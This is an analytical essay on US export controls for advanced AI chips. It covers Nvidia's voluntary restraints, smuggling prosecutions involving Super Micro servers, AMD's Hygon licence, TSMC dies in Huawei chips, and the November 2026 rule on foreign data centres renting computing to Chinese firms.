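A week after the November rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers such as Dell and Super Micro to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The story, which CNA reprinted as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, relied on three unnamed people, who did not know whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment.

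Most of this halt was compliance with the rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips sent to those four countries and to Brazil. One cloud executive complained that the government had given no guidance on carrying it out. Companies with headquarters in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The halt went beyond the law only if it also covered those companies. It quickly led some bankers to stop issuing about $500 million of credit for a Singapore company's plan to lease computing to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

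Before the November rule, Nvidia had set its own limit on rented computing. It reportedly told cloud providers to keep at least 51% of their computing with customers outside China (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Under that limit, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the roughly 758 above which the November rule requires a licence.

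Other steps were stricter. Nvidia reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of approved buyers. Its staff had visited data centres, examined contracts and interviewed end users to weed out shell companies, according to the Polish site Telepolis' *NVIDIA mówi dość. Gigant zaczyna walkę z przemytem*. Nvidia also required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to adopt Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to new chips. Losing that access would be a bigger penalty than any Nvidia attached to its later promises.

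The H200 is the clearest case of Nvidia giving up a lawful sale. BIS allows exports of the chip to China on conditions that include a cap of half the number sold to American customers, Newsday reported. In November 2026 Nvidia told investors that it had stopped selling the chip there even under licence, but it made no promise about the future. It had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

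### The no-sell list

Nvidia also keeps a private list of companies it will not sell to. In May 2025 American investigators asked it for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June it added Megaspeed to the list, according to a joint government statement described in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). For those 17 months, Nvidia's list seems to have been the only measure that barred sales to Megaspeed by name.

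Equipment containing Nvidia chips worth more than $800 million still went to Megaspeed over about eight months after the block, according to shipping records cited in a New York Times investigation, published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The investigation found that Nvidia had at times flouted its own list. Server makers and resellers may also have supplied some of the equipment, because a private list restrains only those who know about it and have agreed to follow it. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

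Outsiders could not have held Nvidia to the promise, because they did not know about it. In 2026 Huang vouched for Megaspeed, Nvidia's own customer, calling his dealings with it "completely normal" and saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there.

These were the promises in early December 2026:

| Promise | Limit | Who declares compliance | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
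| Allied understanding of 2023 | No chipmaking tools above unpublished thresholds for China | Each government | No joint inspector | No published penalty |
| Nvidia's tracking requirement | Neoclouds outside the US must run Fleet Intelligence | The cloud company | BIS, when it audits | Nvidia has named no penalty |
| Nvidia's partner rule in Southeast Asia | New partners must run Fleet Intelligence | The cloud company | Nvidia | No partner status |
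| Nvidia's site checks | Chips must stay where the law permits them | The buyer | Nvidia and server makers | Nvidia has named no penalty |
| Nvidia's 51% guideline | Most computing must go to customers outside China | The cloud company | No known outside check | No known penalty |
| Nvidia's no-sell list | No sales to listed companies | Nvidia | No outside check | No known penalty |
| Nvidia's halt in four countries | No server shipments | Nobody, as Nvidia declined to comment | BIS, where the law requires a licence | Legal penalties, where the law requires a licence |
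| Nvidia's H200 stop | No H200 sales to China | Nvidia, to investors | No known outside check | None, as Nvidia made no promise |

### Checks by people who sell

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they will use them and to accept in-person inspections. It has often left these checks to its own local salespeople and Super Micro's, according to GZERO Media.

A salesperson who reports a problem with a buyer loses the sale, while one who approves the buyer keeps it unless somebody else finds out. Suppose the commission is $50,000 and getting caught would cost the salesperson that commission plus $200,000 in lost earnings. By the diversion condition, approving a doubtful buyer pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 50/250, or 20%. The inspection was supposed to create that chance, but when the seller is also the inspector, exposure depends on police,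 journalists or a colleague who talks.

Prosecutors have accused a few inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. An Nvidia employee was among the people Taiwan charged in August 2026 over servers sent to China.

When a chipmaker asks a partner to check customers, the conflict of interest moves to the partner. In 2024, after the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to investigate how its products were reaching China, Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check their Southeast Asian customers, who had paid them for servers. Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*, a Vietnamese account of a report in The Information, adds that participants in the smuggling described trying to evade Super Micro's inspections.

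Nvidia has a separate trade compliance team, but the New York Times counted only about three dozen people in it, out of 42,000 employees. Japan's trade ministry had a similar number of export inspectors, 34, when Toshiba Machine deceived it.

Nvidia's new chief compliance officer may help, depending on how free that person is to refuse a sale. On 23 November Nvidia said the officer would report to a committee of the board, but a week later it changed this to the board and Huang. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, called the post "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive." That is harsh, given that nobody has yet held the job, but the reporting line matters. In July 2025, weeks after Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed, Huang's travel schedule included two meetings with Megaspeed, though it is not known whether they took place.

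Governments in the buyers' countries could provide a more independent check. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. He has also said that data centres in Malaysia will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Officials could then compare the seller's figures with the buyer's, but neither set of figures would show who was renting the chips.

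### Nvidia's reply

Critics say that Nvidia missed obvious warning signs. Their main example is OBON, a Bangkok company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro, supposedly for data centres in Thailand. American officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space it would have needed. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* quotes Nvidia's reply that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared." Nvidia added that, where the law is clear, US firms follow it as it stands, not as the country's critics would like it to be.

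The first part of the reply is somewhat persuasive. Startups order equipment before they have a building, and Nvidia notes that they can use servers as security to borrow money for the space. A rule against selling to any company without a finished data centre would stop many honest buyers. But in spring 2025 four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at CSIS, that they prevented smuggling partly by checking that customers had the power to run the chips they bought.

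The second part amounts to a claim that Nvidia has no duty to show more restraint than the law requires. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, defends that position. He says Nvidia was growing very fast in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient," and that regulators should say exactly what they want.

The law as written could still count against Nvidia. "Knowledge" of a diversion includes awareness that one is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A multibillion-dollar order from a company with nowhere to put the servers could meet that test, depending on what Nvidia's staff knew at the time.

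## Court records on chips sent through intermediaries

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment in which prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro and that many of them ended up in China. The buyer's region and spending match OBON's, but prosecutors identify it only as Company-1.

American or Taiwanese law forbade the exports in this case and the others below, so the restraint was compulsory. Officials checked only some of the buyers. The court records also differ in how strong they are as evidence. An indictment is an accusation by a grand jury that has heard only the prosecution's evidence. A guilty plea is an admission in court that leads to a conviction without a trial, but it doesn't decide the case against anyone else charged.

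### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors charged three men. Wally Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran its business development. Steven Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Willy Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme in which Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They had executives at Company-1 order servers as if for the company's own use, and the group prepared papers naming Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

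The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025, not of what reached China. Prosecutors have publicly given a minimum value for the diverted servers only for about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025. They allege that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total purchases, went to China in that period. Much of the rest may have gone there too, since prosecutors also describe thousands of missing servers.

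Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of limiting what auditors could see, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space.

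In August 2025, Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors say the defendants had stocked it with non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers. When the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas, and surveillance cameras filmed them.

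It isn't clear whether the replicas fooled the Commerce Department's officer. Even a perfect inspection could have prevented only later shipments, because the $510 million of servers had left about three months before the company's audit and seven months before the government's.

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company, which fits the prosecutors' account of how the men treated its compliance staff. Super Micro cut its ties with them, and in August 2026 it said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior manager until the charges.

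Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, relaying the Taipei Times, reports that his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Sun has admitted his own part in a conspiracy, but the claim that a Super Micro director helped run it remains an allegation.

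### Texas, California and Taiwan

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Texas on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. CyberScoop describes the full amount as sales to Chinese businesses. But Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, a local news report on the court documents, says Hao Global paid its supplier $53 million, about a third of that amount. The chips actually exported may therefore have been worth much less than $160 million.

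Hao Global looked suspicious as a customer. It did no business from its founding in 2014 until October 2024, when it began ordering some of the most powerful chips on the market from a vacant office suite with a fake address.

Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent Fox (2025) gives a sworn account of the case against Yuan. In May 2025 a logistics company told agents about pallets of Nvidia hardware in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent found workers there covering the Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that apparently does not exist. Export filings for similar shipments listed the contents as adapters that needed no licence and the destination as a freight facility near Toronto.

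The agents took away goods worth about $30 million. The people waiting for the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered him $1 million for their return, but wanted to see them first. On 27 May six inspectors, allegedly arranged by Yuan, opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory. The money arrived only after this inspection. Nobody on the selling side of these cases is known to have checked a shipment so thoroughly.

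In a newer case, a grand jury indicted Greg Lui, who owned a computer dealer near Los Angeles called Earthmade, on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) includes the FBI's claim that he sold to the Chinese government. He allegedly gave American manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, and had freight companies send the servers on from those countries.

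In one order from the alleged scheme, Lui bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and a packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as their destination. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that soon afterwards one of his alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If that is true, an official in the transit country knew where the servers were roughly two years before the arrest.

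Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged managers from several companies with illegally selling Super Micro servers to buyers in China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight defendants, while Evertiq's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), citing the Associated Press, counts nine, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro. Stan's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026) gives the number of servers as 130. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* places the charges in September, but August is surely right, because Focus Taiwan reported them on 24 August.

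| | Texas | Lui | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goods** | H100 and H200 chips | Servers with A100 and H100 chips | Servers with B300 chips |
| **Amount** | At least $160 million, including attempts | More than $300 million | 130 servers |
| **Route to China** | Through US warehouses, Singapore and Malaysia | Through Malaysia and Singapore | From Taiwan |
| **Admitted** | Smuggling and unlawful exports, by Hsu and Hao Global | No plea reported | No plea reported |
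| **Only alleged** | The parts played by Yuan and Gong | The whole case | The whole case |
| **Latest reported status** | Hsu was due for sentencing on 18 February 2026; Yuan and Gong were in custody in December 2025 | Arraigned on 1 October 2026; prosecutors asked the court to refuse bail | Charged in August 2026 |

Hsu could get up to ten years in prison, but judges may impose much shorter sentences. In another California case, a Chinese national received a year and a day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

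Hao Global can be fined up to twice its gross gain. If gross gain means profit, a company that pays the maximum fine whenever it is caught breaks even on average if its chance of being caught is one half. The maximum fine would therefore not be enough to deter a company that thought it would probably escape detection, and deterring that company would also depend on the threat of prison for its owner.

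### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider and Nvidia partner, is under investigation, but none of the reports on its blacklisting in late November 2026 mentioned criminal charges. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. The Justice Department is leading a parallel criminal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

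On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products. The listing doesn't establish that Megaspeed diverted anything. The government is likely to refuse licences for sales to any of the seven, although shipments already on their way got 30 days' grace.

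Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business", and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

It is hard to explain why the department took 17 months longer than Nvidia to list Megaspeed. The Korea Times reports that the department had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, and that Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry. Investigators may also have preferred to keep watching Megaspeed, as the CIA reportedly did with Khan.

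A cloud company is an unusually plausible first buyer. It has a legitimate reason to order thousands of chips, and its customers change all the time, so a large order with no named end user looks normal.

### How the paperwork held up

The other first buyers varied widely. Company-1 allegedly needed false leases to look credible. Earthmade was a computer dealer, the sort of company that buys servers to resell. Hao Global found a supplier despite having almost nothing.

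The intermediaries all had an address in a place where the sale needed no licence. American companies can buy these chips freely, and until November 2026 exporters could also ship them to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand without asking BIS. No licensing officer therefore had to review the end-use papers before the goods left, and the seller learned about the final user mainly from the buyer. Most of these defendants allegedly had to deceive only a company that wanted the sale, whereas Toshiba Machine deceived a ministry in 1981.

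Under the November rule, a shipment like Lui's to Kuala Lumpur would generally need a licence. The rule does not cover the first step in Hsu's scheme, because he bought his chips from an American supplier as an American customer.

Intermediaries may have had help from inside the companies whose products went to China. In the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases, prosecutors accuse people who worked for those companies. If the prosecutors are right, some of the people responsible for keeping the restraint were helping to break it.

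### What prosecutions leave out

Court records cover only the schemes that investigators detected, traced to someone they could charge and decided to prosecute. They can't show how many others succeeded, so researchers estimate the total from other evidence. Adding up the amounts in these cases wouldn't even give a reliable minimum, because the Super Micro figure counts purchases, the Texas figure includes attempts, and the Lui figure is an untested claim about completed exports.

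The recent increase in cases may reflect more investigation rather than more smuggling, since most of the conduct dates from 2023 to 2025 and most of the charges from late 2025 and 2026. Because of this timing, the cases also provide no evidence about how well the November 2026 rule works.

The detected schemes may also be unusual. Workers relabelled chips in front of a stranger, and a camera filmed the preparation of the replicas. More careful smugglers would be less likely to appear in court. Prosecutors may also concentrate on the biggest cases, and if so, a typical scheme would be smaller than these. The records also exclude people who considered diverting chips but decided the risk was too great, so they can't be used to measure how much diversion the law prevented.

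### With a promise and no law

If Nvidia and Super Micro had promised not to supply China but no law had required it, the middlemen would have had to hide their activity only from the seller. There would have been no export filings to falsify, no undercover agent, and no court orders for bank records or messages.

Super Micro's compliance staff could still have stopped shipments, as they allegedly did, but someone who wanted the sales could have pressed them to release the shipments. The promise would probably have held only if Liaw and Chang had been unable to influence that decision, and if Company-1 had received each batch only after an outsider had seen the previous one running. The speed of these checks would also have mattered, because so much of the hardware left within three weeks.

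Hsu would have been the easiest to stop. A supplier could have visited Hao Global's office before the first delivery, without any legal powers, and the visit would have exposed the company as a front. He might have found a better front, but that would have taken time and money. But once he had the chips, nothing would have stopped him from sending them to China under their real name.

In Lui's case, the manufacturer was one step further from the user, so it would have needed a contract that let it inspect the customer in Kuala Lumpur as well as Earthmade. The payments were also a clue, because Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, which are unlikely users of AI servers. But the manufacturer could not see Earthmade's bank account. A Malaysian government that had joined the restraint could have passed on the email about the 27 servers.

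In Taiwan, a company's promise to restrict chip exports would have depended partly on the employees now accused of breaking it. The best chance of enforcing it would have been a colleague willing to report them to someone outside the sales team.

Nvidia's own checks may have blocked a sale to alleged smugglers in one case, without help from the police. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three other people with plotting to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the group had "failed to clear our diligence process" and got no chips from Nvidia. But this is Nvidia's own account, and the group might have been able to buy the chips from someone else. Nvidia had a legal reason to be careful, which a company bound only by its promise would lack. Its no-sell list also did not keep its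 chips from reaching Megaspeed.

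## Company and regulatory records on joint ventures, production abroad and rented computing

The defendants in the smuggling cases allegedly lied about where chips were going. Other Chinese companies have gained advanced computing with less deception, and sometimes none, by licensing chip designs, hiring foundries or renting time on chips in another country.

### AMD's licence to Hygon

In April 2016 AMD, an American chip designer that was then losing money, agreed to license its x86 server processor technology to a Chinese partner, Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), for $293 million plus royalties. The licence covered the general-purpose chips that run most data centres, not AI chips. According to AMD, no export control covered the technology. AMD hadn't promised to withhold it either, so by the company's account the deal broke neither a law nor a voluntary restraint.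 The deal was public, and the technology site SemiAccurate wrote about it that same month (Demerjian 2016).

The partners set up two companies in Chengdu with similar names. AMD owned 51% of Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology (HMC), which held the licence. THATIC owned 70% of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, known as Hygon, and AMD the other 30%. Hygon adapted AMD's design. HMC hired a foundry to make the chips and sold them to Hygon, which packaged them and sold them in China. AMD probably needed two companies because its rights to x86 came partly from Intel, and a company that AMD controlled could use those rights more easily than one that THATIC controlled.

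Hygon's first processor, the Dhyana, appeared in 2018 and closely resembled AMD's server chips. A limit on processor shipments would not have prevented this, because AMD had supplied a design and the right to use it.

AMD defended the deal in June 2019, saying it had briefed the Commerce and Defense Departments from 2015, that no agency had objected, and that Commerce had told it the technology was not restricted. It also said the licensed processors were slower than others already on sale and that it had taken steps to stop its partner from using them to develop later generations. Some Pentagon officials had reportedly wanted the government committee that screens foreign investment to review the deal, but AMD said the committee had no authority to do so.

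The legal defence looks sound, but the point about speed is less convincing, because a company that adapts a processor design and brings it to market learns more than one that buys the finished chip. Hygon has since released several newer processors, though outsiders can't easily tell how much of each is based on AMD's work.

On 21 June 2019, the Commerce Department put five Chinese organisations on the Entity List, including "AMD's Chinese affiliate Higon" (Bloomberg News, *U.S. adds Chinese technology companies to export blacklist*, 2019). The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), gives THATIC as another name for Higon. It also states that Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers, was Higon's majority owner and that Higon had interests in both Chengdu companies.

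Rules based on ownership can miss companies in a chain like this. If Sugon held 51% of Higon, its indirect share of Hygon was 51% of Higon's 70%, or about 36%. A rule that multiplied the shares and required a majority would therefore not have covered Hygon. A rule based on control would have, because Sugon controlled Higon, which controlled Hygon. Neither rule would have covered HMC, because AMD owned most of it.

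After the listing, American companies needed a licence to supply these firms, and the government would refuse one by default. AMD had said shortly before that it did not plan to license later designs, so the listing may have had little effect on future licensing. The listing could not recover the design Hygon already had, much as the arms embargo could not recover the drawings for weapons that South Africa was building under licence.

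### TSMC's chips in Huawei's products

Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence. The rules applied to TSMC because it used American technology. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip.

TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order reportedly matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. The listing reflects the department's suspicions and is not a court finding.

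IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei obtained more than two million dies through shell companies. By its count, TSMC made more than three million dies in all for Chinese companies' AI work, only some of them in breach of US rules. IFP reported in spring 2025 that TSMC faced a possible $1 billion fine.

Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, so two million dies would be enough for about a million chips. IFP estimates that each 910C runs trained models about 60% as fast as an H100. If Huawei could package all the dies and find enough memory, the million chips would match about 600,000 H100s at that task. That is roughly double Epoch AI's total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents for chips allegedly diverted or missing. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's unit measures total computing power, while IFP's figure measures speed on one kind of task. Some dies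 also went into the weaker 910B. Even so, one foundry may have supplied Huawei with as much computing power as all the chips in Epoch AI's total.

The restraint was compulsory but poorly verified. TSMC knew how many dies it had made, but it had only its customer's word about who would use them. An outsider discovered the breach by opening a finished product, too late to stop the deliveries.

#### The foundry due diligence rule

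BIS responded in January 2025 with the rule that requires foundries to presume an advanced logic chip is restricted. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, explains that foundries had previously relied on designers and end users to tell them how powerful a chip was. The rule covers all logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre technology or better, whatever their purpose.

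In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) restated three ways for a foundry or packaging firm to overcome the presumption. The chip's designer could have BIS approval, the designer could meet set criteria for "authorized" status, or an approved firm could package the chip. According to CSIS, an authorized designer had to be in Taiwan or a close American ally and could not have its headquarters in China.

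For designers outside those categories, the rule depends mainly on the number of transistors in the finished chip. CSIS says the threshold for control fell from 50 billion, for chips with high-bandwidth memory, to between 30 and 40 billion, depending on the memory and the year of export. Counting transistors has an advantage over questioning customers, because the factory that makes a chip knows its size even if a shell company lies about whom it is acting for.

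The rule may also force a foundry to refuse a harmless chip because nobody with the right status will vouch for it. BIS receives regular reports on a foundry's customers, but CSIS doubts that BIS has enough capacity to check what companies tell it.

CSIS expected that the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule, issued at the same time, would together close most of the loopholes. The Diffusion Rule was meant to address chips in foreign data centres, but the Trump administration never enforced it, so Chinese companies could keep renting those chips for almost two more years.

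In November 2026 BIS also tightened the foundry rule. CSIS had advised Chinese designers, who could not obtain approved or authorised status, to find an approved packaging firm outside China to vouch for their chips. The new rule largely prevents this. According to the National Law Review (2026), a foundry or packaging firm can no longer rely on such assurances if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, one of many other listed countries or one of the five countries that now need licences for AI chips.

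The change also affects companies in some US partner countries. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is located. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) says the rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from buying them through foreign subsidiaries and branches. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026).

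The requirement has a gap inside the United States, because a sale from Nvidia to another company in California is not an export, even if the buyer is Chinese-owned.

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found two such buyers in company filings. RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, belongs to Shenzhen-based Yuxing InfoTech. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of its incorporation and later gained a status that brings priority access to advanced chips. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

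This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known mainly for importing whisky. The two firms appear to be connected through a chairman. A list of shareholders might not reveal such a link, so ownership checks would need to cover who runs a company as well as who owns it.

The second buyer, Aivres, builds servers and holds Nvidia's highest partner status. It used the name of the Chinese company Inspur until the United States put several Inspur companies on the Entity List in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the list. CBS News treats Inspur as Aivres's parent company, but the Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* reports that Inspur owns one third of Aivres's parent. If so, a test based only on majority ownership might not connect Aivres with Inspur.

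Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of advanced equipment to Southeast Asian buyers in roughly the two years to February 2026, according to trade records that the New York Times analysed and CBS News cited. About $3 billion of this was for computers with Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's leading products. The equipment went to two cloud companies in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani, which served Alibaba and ByteDance.

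Megaspeed's nationality is disputed. In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov traces the company to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created in 2023. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. Whether an exporter needed a licence could depend on which account was correct.

Anyone who judged Nvidia's restraint by its customers' billing addresses would have badly underestimated its sales to Chinese companies. Nvidia used to report sales by billing address, but in November 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which added $7.9 billion to its reported 2024 sales to China, according to CBS News. The figure is not an estimate of evasion, because Nvidia could lawfully sell some of its less powerful chips to Chinese companies.

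### From California to a data centre in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal followed one group of Aivres servers to their user. In mid-2024 Aivres began negotiating with Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom company, which bought 32 server racks for about $100 million. The racks held 72 Blackwell chips each, 2,304 in total. Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had helped it find a customer, INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. By October 2025 the servers were in Jakarta and workers were installing them.

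The law allowed each company's part in the deal. Nvidia sold to an American company, Aivres sold to an Indonesian one, and INF received no hardware. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules as long as INF did not use the chips to help Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes. INF said it did no military research, and the Journal found no evidence that anyone had broken the law.

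Renting has disadvantages for the user. INF had no physical access to the chips, and an operator can close a customer's account, whereas nobody can easily recover a smuggled server. Moving data is also a problem, and the Journal had earlier reported that some Chinese companies carried hard drives abroad in suitcases. But a company that only wants to train a model can take the finished model home, and closing its account later won't undo the training.

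The practice was much larger than the Jakarta deal. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms, and that the total added was roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

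BIS advised for years that rented computing was outside its rules, but in May 2025 it issued a policy statement on supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that such sales became a warning sign of possible military use. They were still not forbidden in themselves.

### The November 2026 rule

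The BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers this kind of renting. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The data centre can be in any country outside the United States, including an American ally.

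*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) calculates that far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips would reach the threshold of about 750 H100s.

| Nvidia hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

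The 32 racks in Jakarta have a combined TPP of about 83 million, almost seven times the threshold. If INF rented all of them, selling those racks today would need a licence.

#### Linked data centres and new uses

The rule adds up computing across data centres that share their work over a network. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, their total of 12.7 million exceeds it and the exporter needs a licence.

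The threshold applies to what a data centre provides, not to what each customer receives. Ten small Chinese companies that each rented 100 H100s at the same site would together exceed it, but a single Chinese company with 700 H100s at each of two unconnected sites apparently would not. The threshold probably restricts training large models more than running them for many users, because only training is difficult to split across separate sites.

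The duty continues after delivery. Morrison Foerster explain that if an operator bought chips to serve Indonesian banks and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the change counts as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies on a "significant" scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably means more than 12 million TPP.

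BIS also exempted computing systems that the operator uses only to rank or suggest products and content, as a shopping site or video app does. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. This exemption is hard to verify because chips that rank videos can also train language models. Checking where the chips are would not reveal a breach, so somebody would have to examine what they were running.

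#### Who has to ask

An exporter must now find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China or the other listed countries owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. The National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The exporter may also need to know about those customers' own customers, because the rule covers a non-Chinese company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

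If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead. This is a large change from the earlier standard, under which a seller who received a plausible answer had little to fear. Even operators who want to comply may struggle to do so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that their existing contracts may not entitle them to the information.

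The restraint is compulsory, but verifying it still depends heavily on companies with an interest in the sale. The operator decides what to ask its customers, and the exporter passes their answers to BIS if BIS asks for them.

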